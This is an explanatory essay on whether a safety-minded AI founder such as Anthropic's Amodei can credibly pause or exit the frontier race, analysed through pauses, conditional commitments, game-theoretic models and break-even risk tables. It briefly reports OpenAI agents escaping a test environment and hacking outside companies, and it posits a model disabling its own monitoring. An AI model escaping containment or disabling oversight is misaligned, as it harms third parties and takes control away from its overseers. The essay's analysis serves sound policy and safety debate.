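# Can a safety-motivated founder credibly leave an AI race they criticize?

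## What it means to leave a race one has warned about

A safety-motivated founder starts or leads a company building a technology they publicly call dangerous, and gives reducing that danger as a reason for building it. The clearest example in artificial intelligence (AI) is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam Altman, chief executive of its rival OpenAI, fits the definition less closely. Both companies work at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work that advances them.

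Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it. In his view, a careful company near the front can therefore lower the risk for everyone, because other developers copy its safety methods and have to compete with it for staff and customers who care about safety. He regards stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He qualifies that last belief in parentheses: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

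The warnings are serious. In the earlier essay of the pair, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Altman said on a podcast that his confidence was "not super-high" that developers could switch on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, without something going wrong for people (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is Near*, 2026). Six days before the podcast came out, he had called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

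The promise to stop matters a great deal for people who warn about the AI race but keep building. Without it, even a careful developer will go on building no matter what happens. Whether a founder could stop in a way that others would believe, and whether stopping would do any good, depends first on what stopping means.

### Kinds of exit

The smallest way to leave is to resign. *'They're playing with our lives'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI firms of recklessly rushing to build self-improving models that could threaten human survival. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. The new element, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), was that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies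 may be racing towards catastrophe. If a founder resigns, the models, the chips and nearly all the staff stay at the company, under somebody who may worry less about the risks.

A pause is a stop that the developer can reverse. Pauses vary widely in what they halt. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 applied to the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) describes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company that holds back a release keeps the model from customers but can still use it in-house to build the next one.

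Anthropic also took two steps that directly affect development. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, as Landymore notes. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, a delay that Amodei said could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei calls the general policy pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training, so the policy is for a company that intends to stay in the race.

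A developer exits the race, in the strict sense, when it permanently stops work that advances the frontier. It can still stay in business. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each advance a dangerous technology until they choose to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built, and the model assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. A real company could try this by selling its existing models and spending the proceeds on safety research. It is less clear whether the company could pay its bills. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public.

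Closing the company and selling it are harsher ways to leave, and they affect everyone else quite differently. Closure disperses the staff and frees the chips for others to use. A sale gives the buyer the trained models, the team and the computing power in working order, so the work may continue without delay after the founder leaves.

A founder can also stop competing and join a rival's project. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence first. Joining a rival removes one competitor but strengthens another, so it makes sense only if the founder trusts the other project with that added strength.

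### Stops with conditions attached

An unconditional stop takes effect whatever anyone else does. Founders have mostly offered conditional commitments, which are promises to act only if a stated event occurs. That event is usually a sign of danger or a matching stop by rivals.

Amodei has used both conditions. The condition in the parenthesis about stopping is danger, since Anthropic would stop if its leaders came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. On 6 December 2026 he used the other, writing that the US industry should not pause unless China joins, as The Express Tribune reported in *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" and added "but we should try".

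A proposal to stop only after an event that its proponent thinks very unlikely commits nobody to much, but it may still be the right policy. Amodei thinks a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety work. By contrast, a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is", according to an Anthropic statement that Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

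The danger condition has a different weakness, because it depends on what a few people believe, which outsiders cannot check. The two conditions can also conflict. Suppose alarming evidence appears at Anthropic while Chinese developers carry on. The company might have to stop under the November essay, but American companies should keep going under the December post. The first statement concerns a single firm and the second a national industry, and Amodei may well have a view that reconciles them. But a competitor could not work out from the two statements what Anthropic would do in that situation. The 14-day wait is a far smaller promise, but an inspector with access to the company could check when it began and whether 14 days had passed.

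### Who has to believe it

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, because the promiser will have an interest in keeping it or will be unable to break it. Here, the others are three groups who want to know different things.

Rivals want to know whether a company's stop will last and whether they can verify it. They have little reason to care about its motives, since a company that runs out of money has stopped just as surely as one that stops on principle. The coordinated pause that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 therefore included verification. *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the scheme would let advanced labs check that competitors around the world had stopped or slowed. In September Amodei proposed doing this with embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who would have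 the kind of access employees have, much like the supervisors who sometimes sit inside banks. Anthropic committed to accepting them without waiting for others. They could confirm that a training run has stopped, but not whether it will resume later.

Governments and the public have a different worry, which is whether the founder means the warning. A company near the front may gain from rules that keep every company in its current position, so its call for restraint can be read cynically. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts how the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. The cynical reading followed within days. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation republished by EconoTimes, asked in its headline whether this was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Landymore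 responded to Altman's later worries with "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The endorsements were cheap talk, statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody, and an insincere chief executive could have made every one of them. This audience needs to see a costly signal, an act that an insincere company would lose too much by copying.

Staff and investors ask whether the stop will happen, because their careers and money depend on it. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But Mowshowitz takes the same filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone, beyond accepting the evaluators, and that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.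 The first part of that reading is now slightly out of date, since Anthropic did slow down alone a month later, by weeks. Employees do not seem to expect more. Over 1,200 of them across the leading companies signed a petition in which they acknowledge that no single lab is in a position to slow down unilaterally, Axios reports. Anthropic has also removed an earlier pledge to halt development if it fails to control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times.

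Satisfying all three groups at once is hard. When a company assures shareholders that it will keep up with its competitors, the competitors hear it too. They will probably give more weight to a securities filing than to an essay, because misleading statements in a filing carry legal liability.

### Some game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its central notion is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own, though the result can be bad for all of them.

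In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, each of two players does better by competing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. Axios applies the label to the AI labs. A race can look like a prisoner's dilemma in each round without being one overall. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a two-company game of this kind from earlier work by Domingos and Han. In each round, a Safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5, and Unsafe earns more in that round whatever the other company picks. But every Unsafe choice adds to the risk that the company loses everything it has earned at the end of the race, including the prize. A company that considers only the current round will therefore always choose Unsafe, but it may choose Safe if it considers the whole race.

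In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help and the hare if not, so there are two equilibria, and reaching the better one requires trust. Fudenberg and Koh find that an AI race can be a stag hunt, depending on the risk. While the risk is low relative to the profit from continuing, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

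It is hard to tell from AI leaders' statements which type of game the present race is. The games differ in what a player would do after the others had already stopped. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would also pause, and answered "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that. These answers don't show whether either man would keep racing after the others had stopped, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a joint stop to a joint race.

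Backward induction solves a game played in steps by working out what the last player to move will do, then what the player before will do knowing that, and so on back to the start. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every player's plan remains their best choice at every point the game could reach. This rules out threats and promises that a player would not carry out when the time came.

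### A promise in two stages

Suppose a founder promises to stop if a danger sign appears, such as a test in which the company's model disables its own monitoring. A rival hears the promise and decides whether to hold back or race. Later the sign appears (for simplicity, everyone knows that it will), and the founder decides whether to stop. The payoffs below include everything each side cares about, including money and the fear of disaster, with the founder's listed first.

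| | Founder stops at the sign | Founder continues |
|---|---|---|
| Rival held back | 6, 6 | 8, 1 |
| Rival raced | 0, 5 | 4, 4 |

Once the rival has chosen, the founder does better by continuing, getting 8 rather than 6 if the rival held back and 4 rather than 0 if it raced. The rival can predict this, so it expects 1 from holding back and 4 from racing. It therefore races, as it would have without the promise, and both get 4.

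The founder need not have lied when promising to stop. At the outset, the founder benefits if the rival believes the promise. If the founder were bound to stop, the rival would hold back, because that would give it 6 rather than 5, and the founder would also get 6. Once the rival has held back, however, keeping the promise only makes the founder worse off. Economists call this change in incentives time inconsistency. At the start, the founder would give up as much as 2 for a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalizes the later choice.

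Being believed does not always help the founder. If the rival's 5 were a 7, having the field to itself would outweigh the danger, so the rival would race even if it fully believed the promise, and the founder, bound by that promise, would get 0.

Investors can make the same calculation. Suppose the company will be worth $80 billion if it continues past the sign and $20 billion if it stops. Investors who believed the promise would value it at $20 billion, so if it raises money at $80 billion, they didn't believe it. Real prices are harder to interpret because the sign may never appear. If investors give it a one-in-ten chance, and the company is worth $80 billion without it, a believer would value the company at $74 billion and a sceptic at $80 billion. An outsider would struggle to tell from the price whether investors believed the promise.

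Now suppose the founder has a stronger conscience, which lowers the payoff from continuing past the sign by 3, from 8 to 5 if the rival held back and from 4 to 1 if the rival raced. This founder stops if the rival held back (6 beats 5) and continues if the rival raced (1 beats 0). A rival that knew this would hold back, but it cannot see the founder's conscience. If it thinks the founder has this stronger conscience with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 5*p*, from holding back and a certain 4 from racing. It therefore holds back only if *p* is above 60%.

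## What changes when one developer stops

Even if everyone believed a founder's promise to stop, the founder would still need a reason to think that stopping helps. People who worry about AI argued over this in autumn 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander attacked a position he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which a company that takes alignment seriously (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) must stop even if it expects the race to go on without it, and employees who share the worry should quit.

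Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a pause that companies and governments all agree on. He thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the careful companies widen their lead and pause among themselves just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They then use that lead to make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. A careful company that has already left the race can't do this because it no longer has a lead.

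### The case for taking part

The case for staying in the race begins with the claim that somebody will build the technology anyway, and Amodei fears that authoritarian powers would. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what is profitable for companies to build. That is a good reply to fatalism about what governments can do, but it is less help to a single company deciding whether to stop. Its founder can believe that regulation could end the race and still expect the race to continue until that happens.

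The argument about authoritarian powers applies poorly to a single company's exit. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, the companies closest to building the same systems would be OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and neither belongs to an authoritarian state. China would gain only if the exit slowed the American field by more than its lead over China, and Amodei thinks that lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The remaining argument is that other American companies would build the same systems about as soon. But an exit that delayed those systems by several months would be worth something even if other companies still built them, given how much Amodei hopes to gain from an extra year or two of safety work.

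The next premise is that whoever took over would be less careful. Anthropic makes this argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also notes that this situation has not yet arisen, so the argument is a forecast. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, this argument was the company's main justification for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive at the company as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

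Whether Anthropic is more careful than other labs is disputed. Amodei says it has given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, at many points for the sake of its mission. The forum thread *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes a summary of a long critique whose author accuses the leadership of walking back safety commitments, misleading stakeholders and lobbying against strong regulation, and concludes that staff should treat Anthropic as a normal frontier lab. Amodei concedes that Anthropic has had incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents, though less severe. The evidence supports a difference in how careful the labs are, but one of degree, and nobody has measured how large it is.

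Differences in safety between labs may also be too small to matter if every lab would lose control of a superintelligence it built. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

Buterin also objects that anyone can use this premise. He compares Plan C with an American technology entrepreneur's openly domineering version of the same idea, and finds that in practice both lead to the same conclusion: "we are the good guys", so we should accelerate. A rule that lets the good side race lets everyone race, because every side thinks it is the good one. Alexander replied that he favours bargains from which all sides gain. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him ranking a mutual pause first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second, and accepting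 some risk that those companies fail to agree. This ranking shows that he doesn't prefer a race, but it doesn't explain how a company can know that it is the careful one when its competitors believe the same about themselves.

### What a place at the frontier buys

The last premise is influence over rivals, research and law. Amodei's best evidence on rivals comes from hiring. He asks recruits who join because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice because it helps them get the job. Scaling policies had a similar purpose. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise them in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, explains in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they were meant to push developers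 to work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic says in an announcement with the same title that some parts of its theory of change worked as hoped and others did not. It had expected that the world would see the danger clearly by the time models became very capable, and that governments would help with safeguards too difficult for one company.

Amodei acknowledges that this influence has a drawback, because "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company can still pull others upward from behind, just less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes that as a reason not to push for first place. If a company in second place has much of the influence, taking the lead accelerates the field further while adding rather little influence. But this argument supports slowing down, not closing, since a company that closes no longer has a position from which to pull others upward.

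Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. Some safety work can only happen inside a lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith describes leaving a large charitable funder in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, a job nobody outside Anthropic can do. The scaling policy goes further and warns that responsible developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research. That is too strong for a company that stops training but keeps its models. Its researchers could keep studying them for as long as it could pay for the computing power, though their results would gradually become less relevant to the newest systems elsewhere.

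As a frontier developer, Anthropic has gained influence over AI legislation, and it has sometimes used that influence to ask for less regulation. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, listed three state transparency laws that Anthropic had helped to pass, in California, New York and Illinois. He also proposed mandatory outside testing of frontier models, modeled on aircraft certification, with a government power to block unsafe releases. Critics point to the company's positions before it endorsed such laws. Amodei expressed mixed feelings about SB 1047, a stricter California bill of 2024, in two public letters. In 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly criticized the New York bill for broad definitions and heavy fines before the company came to support it. No one knows whether lawmakers would have passed stronger laws without Anthropic. They would have had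 one fewer lobbyist to satisfy, but no frontier company would have told them that regulation was workable.

### Where the people, chips and customers go

A developer's exit does the most good when rivals take over little of its work, staff, computing power and customers. The share they take over, called replacement, varies greatly among these four.

Engineers who train frontier models could find work at a rival within weeks. Some would refuse, and the rest would take their methods with them. The safety-minded staff are harder to predict. They might make rivals more careful by joining their safety teams, but people who set policy at Anthropic would be in the minority at OpenAI or Google. They might also start another lab. The April Fools' post *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic* urges them to resign in alarm and found a safer frontier lab, governed by a nonprofit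 board that can fire the chief executive. The joke is that former OpenAI staff had already left to found a safer lab when they started Anthropic, and that the proposed structure is OpenAI's.

A related worry is that a campaign to make AI companies quit is most likely to succeed with the company most open to moral pressure, which would leave the race to those that are harder to persuade. Those who favour an exit answer that employees at other labs have friends at Anthropic, and would take the danger more seriously after watching those friends give up their jobs and fortunes.

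When a developer leaves the AI race, its rivals can still use the chips it rented. Anthropic has rented large amounts of computing power from Google, which owns a rival lab and could use that capacity itself. Other suppliers would look for new customers, most likely AI companies. Cancelling contracts as large as Anthropic's might discourage companies from building data centres, so total capacity could still grow more slowly than it otherwise would. But the departing company would keep the most chips from rivals by continuing to pay for them.

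Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cost almost nothing to copy, so rivals could obtain them in full. A company that stopped could prevent this by deleting its weights, but that would end its own research on them, and its lenders might object to the destruction of its most valuable asset. If it kept them, it would have to guard them against theft for years on a shrinking budget.

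The developer's customers would switch to the closest substitute, and their spending would help fund a competitor's next training run. The developer could slow this by continuing to sell its existing models, but only until they seemed outdated, which at the pace of 2026 might take months.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a plan that would reduce several of these losses. Under the plan, a frontier lab announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Staff move to alignment and product work, so they stay at the company, and it still has something to sell. If the pause fails to persuade others to pause, the lab resumes training. Irving accuses Alexander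 of arguing against a weaker version in which the company simply shuts down.

### Whether the remaining labs would hurry less

With one fewer competitor, each remaining lab has somewhat less reason to rush a release to keep its customers and investors. If the developer that stops was a front-runner, the others also lose its demonstrations of what works, and that loss would probably slow the field more than the reduced pressure would. When OpenAI showed in 2024 that a model could solve harder problems by reasoning at length before answering, other developers put large sums into the same method. They might have found it anyway, but OpenAI's success showed them where to spend.

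The economics blogger Nicholas Decker expects the opposite effect on risk. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), he argues that safety measures such as heavier monitoring take money and time, so a company can sustain them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused, trailing ones would catch up and take bigger risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post; Decker says his views are independent of it.) But his example assumes that the leaders pause together. If only one of several leaders leaves, the others keep their lead over the trailing companies and might find safety measures easier to sustain with one fewer rival. Whether they would also stop is a strategic choice that depends on how dangerous they think the race has become.

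### The alarm

Supporters of an exit often emphasize the shock it would cause more than the engineers the race would lose. A company near the top of the most valuable industry in the world would be closing its main business because it thought the product might kill everyone. Its founders and staff would be giving up enormous wealth. Officials who ignore essays about the danger might respond to that.

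Sceptics point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with very little explanation and he returned within days. The episode is mostly remembered as a boardroom fight. Defenders of the alarm theory can fairly reply that the board never announced a danger to the public. On that reading, the episode shows why a company that stops would need to present evidence of what frightened it. Without that evidence, people would have to guess the reason, and many would assume the company had run out of money.

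Governments have responded to evidence from companies that were still building AI. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a striking ability to attack computer systems, had made the risks undeniable, and that many policymakers had become more open to acting. Events moved faster in September. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts that Coxon resigned only days before Amodei called for pacing and rival labs endorsed his call. The resignation may have helped, but the causes Amodei names are AI's growing part in building its own successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents. By November, a White House accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to the outside evaluators he had proposed. Amodei is not a neutral witness to his own influence, but this is still some progress without a lab leaving the race. No frontier lab has closed in protest,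 so there is no such case to compare it with.

A founder's warning can also backfire with governments. In the same June essay, Amodei predicts that powerful AI will be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. An official who believed both that prediction and the exit announcement might decide that the work should continue faster and under government control.

### A break-even calculation

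Suppose four labs, one more careful than the rest, are equally likely to build the decisive system, the one whose safety determines how things turn out. As an illustration, since nobody has measured these numbers, say the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful lab builds it and 20% if another does. While the careful lab stays, the overall risk is a quarter of 10% plus three-quarters of 20%, or 17.5%. If it leaves and nothing else changes, the risk is 20%. Leaving is therefore safer only if the alarm it causes lowers the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points.

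Suppose the founder's exit has a chance *q* of causing a joint slowdown that cuts the risk to 10%. The risk if the founder leaves is then (20 − 10*q*)%, or 17.5% when *q* is 25%. If *q* is above 25%, the founder should leave.

Next, suppose the careful lab's presence adds two percentage points to every lab's risk, because a fourth front-runner makes them all hurry. Staying would then carry a risk of 19.5%, and leaving would break even at a *q* of 5%. If the lab's presence added more than 2.5 points, leaving would be better even with no chance of a slowdown.

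The result moves just as far when other inputs change, one at a time:

| Change to the first example | Risk if the lab stays | Risk if it leaves and no slowdown follows | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 20% | 25% |
| Its presence adds 2 points to every lab's risk | 19.5% | 20% | 5% |
| Its own risk is 18%, so it is only slightly more careful | 19.5% | 20% | 5% |
| Rivals grow less careful without its example, and their risk rises to 22% | 17.5% | 22% | 37.5% |
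| Its quarter share passes to a reckless lab with a 30% risk | 17.5% | 22.5% | 40% |
| Staying has its own 20% chance of bringing about the slowdown | 16% | 20% | 40% |
| A joint slowdown cuts the risk only to 15% | 17.5% | 20% | 50% |

The break-even does not depend on the overall size of the risk, which people dispute a great deal. If every risk in the first example were ten times smaller, so that the careful lab's was 1% and the others' 2%, the break-even would still be 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Trent. Decker sees no realistic path to that outcome for at least three years. They could disagree about this and still agree on whether one lab's exit would raise or lower the risk. The size of the risk does matter when a founder weighs it against the benefits of AI, which the calculation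 leaves out. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny will not give up years of medical progress to reduce it.

Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree less than their tone suggests. Mowshowitz agrees that a coordinated pause is the best outcome and that a good share of the futures in which people survive may come from the fallback. As Mowshowitz summarizes him, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to people who hold some combination of four beliefs, three of which are inputs to the calculation. If alignment is nearly hopeless in a race, the careful lab's advantage shrinks towards zero, as in the row where its own risk is 18%. If racing uses up valuable time, the lab's presence adds to everyone's risk. If quitting raises awareness and helps bring about a pause, *q* is high. Mowshowitz is unsure about the first belief and thinks people who quit loudly obviously do get results. He adds that SURA might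 still be right even if all four beliefs were false, because the list is incomplete.

The remaining belief is that building something that might kill everyone is wrong regardless of the expected results. This is a deontological claim, one that judges an act by a rule. The mathematician Olle Häggström comes close to it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid it. He is scathing about Anthropic's 14-day wait, which would add a total of 84 days if six more generations of Claude led to disaster. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days per model, but Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt that without guarantees that its competitors will do the same.

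People who reject such rules sometimes compare the careful lab to a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation because the patient will otherwise die. The comparison holds only if the patient is already dying, which is the first premise of the case for taking part, and has consented to the operation. No AI company has such consent.

For those who accept the arithmetic, the row in which staying might itself produce a slowdown deserves more attention than it gets. Amodei is trying to bring one about from inside the race. The relevant *q* is therefore how much likelier governments are to act if a founder leaves than if the same founder stays and keeps lobbying. The two camps have almost no common evidence on this. Exit supporters think that giving up a fortune in protest would get attention that essays do not. Amodei's record suggests that officials listen to the company with the alarming model.

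Irving's reversible pause makes it less risky to find out whether rivals will slow down too. Suppose the careful lab loses only some of its position in a failed pause, so that its chance of building the decisive system falls from 25% to 20%. The risk after failure is then 18%, and the pause breaks even if it has just over a 6% chance of causing the joint slowdown. But a pause that rivals expect to end will alarm them less, so its *q* is probably lower too. Someone also has to decide when the pause has failed. Irving makes a related objection to promises to pause only if others do. Such promises require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors intend, which he says companies tend not to do.

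## When stopping first leads rivals to stop

No frontier lab has closed in protest, so there is no data on how often rivals would follow. Economists have instead studied when it would be in rivals' interest to stop too.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later ones build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level once, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI turns out safe if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so being careful slows a team down. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures its enmity towards the others.

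Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is. Each team chooses a safety level of 1/2, so disaster follows half the time. With five teams, it follows 80% of the time. If the enmity between the two teams fell to 1/2, both would choose complete safety. If the enmity stays at 1 but the two teams can see each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds, because the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and the lead is often small.

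These teams all choose at once, so none can see another slow down and respond. Studying an exit requires a model in which rivals can react.

### Leaving for good

Fudenberg and Koh present a model in *Racing to Ruin*, which takes its question from remarks by Hassabis and Amodei at Davos. The model assumes that two firms advance at the same speed and that neither can restart after stopping, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure might cost too much.

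Write *x* for a firm's own technology level and *y* for its rival's. The firm's profit per unit of time, π(*x*, *y*), rises with *x* and falls with *y*. While either firm is still developing, disaster can strike at a hazard rate λ, the chance of disaster per unit of time. This rate depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and it never falls as that technology advances. A disaster wipes out both firms' profits permanently, whichever firm caused it. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and the profits continue. Each firm maximizes

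∫ e^(−*rs* − Λ(*s*)) π(*x*(*s*), *y*(*s*)) d*s*,

which adds up its profits at every future time *s*, discounted at the rate *r* and weighted by e^(−Λ(*s*)), the chance that no disaster has happened by then.

Once a firm's rival has stopped, a little more development would raise all the firm's later profits by some percentage, but would also put all of them at risk. The firm therefore stops once the hazard rate is at least as high as the rate at which further progress raises its profit. If progress raises profit by 30% a year, the firm continues while the hazard is 20% a year and stops when it reaches 30%. The race can go no further than the lowest technology level at which a firm would stop immediately if its rival had stopped at that same level. In symbols, this is the lowest *t* at which ∂log π(*x*, *t*)/∂*x*, measured at *x* = *t*, is no greater than λ(*t*).

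The proof uses backward induction. Suppose both firms reach the ceiling still racing, and each can immediately see what the other does. If one stops, the other is left racing alone and stops too, because a lone firm at the ceiling prefers to stop. Either firm can therefore end the danger by stopping, and then enjoy its profits safely. If it continues, its best outcome is to pull ahead while its rival stands still, and beyond the ceiling even that is worse than stopping. The rival may well advance too, which is worse still. So both firms stop, and the race never passes the ceiling. The argument extends to more than two firms. Each firm that stops knows the remaining firms will see it, down to the last one, which prefers to stop anyway.

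If one firm leaves below the ceiling, the remaining firm doesn't stop at once. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the value of the market grows with a firm's technology, and the firm's share of it depends on its lead. With the settings used for one of their charts, the ceiling is at about 3.5 units of progress. It would be at 1.0 if market shares did not depend on technology, so competition for customers accounts for most of that progress. If one firm left at level 1, its rival would continue to about 2.3, compared with about 1.9 if the firm left at the start.

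An early exit can therefore shorten a race even when nobody follows it immediately. The survivor faces a weaker competitor and has less market share left to win, so it sooner becomes unwilling to take further risks. But this depends on the market. In another of their examples, progress brings the same percentage gain regardless of the rival's position, and the survivor continues to the ceiling however early the other firm leaves.

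### When news travels slowly

The proof requires rivals to see a stop immediately. In reality, rivals learn of a developer's change of pace only after a delay, called the detection lag. During this lag, the firm that stopped earns less and less as its rival improves, and the danger continues because the rival is still developing.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a constant hazard of 1, a discount rate of 0.1, and profits that rise at a rate of 0.5 with a firm's own progress and fall at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. If the lag averages one unit of time, a firm's prospects, in multiples of its current profit, are as follows:

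| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms race forever | 1.2 |
| It stops first, and its rival stops on finding out | 4.7 |
| Its rival has stopped, and it stops on finding out | 6.9 |
| Both stop at the same moment | 10 |

Each firm does much better by stopping first than by racing forever, but better still by stopping second. Each therefore waits for the other to stop, in a war of attrition where the delay hurts both. The delay is limited when firms quickly detect each other's stops, because a firm that holds out gains only until it learns that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that, with fast enough detection, the race overshoots the ceiling by an amount of the same order as the average detection lag.

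If the lag is too long, stopping first is worse than racing forever, and a race that never ends becomes an equilibrium, though equilibria in which both firms stop still exist. In the example, the lag is too long when it averages more than 15 units of time. The limit is this high because the example uses an extreme hazard of 1, which leaves only a 37% chance of getting through a single unit of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is 7.

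If a founder closes the company, rivals would hear about it the same day. It is harder for them to tell that a company has given up frontier work if it keeps selling its products, because from outside it looks much like a company between releases.

### A rival that might never stop

So far, each firm has known that the other would stop if stopping made sense. Suppose instead that each firm thinks the other might never stop. The economists call a firm that never stops "crazy", but it may have leaders who dismiss the danger, or investors or a government that would not let it stop.

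Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational, meaning that it would stop under the right conditions. With the same numbers as before and an average lag of two units of time, there are three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
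| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may all stop at once, or may race forever |
| Above 17% | Two rational firms probably stop |

In the middle zone, a firm is willing to stop at an agreed moment but not to stop first. In the top zone, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise keep racing for too long. Some risk remains, but it shrinks quickly as trust grows. If each firm thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4%.

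The percentages are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing in this example. If the hazard falls from 1 to 0.6, racing becomes less ruinous and the middle zone disappears. A firm will then stop first only if it believes the chance that its rival is rational is above 38%, and below that every equilibrium ends in disaster. People who think the danger is moderate therefore need much more trust in their rivals than people who think it is extreme.

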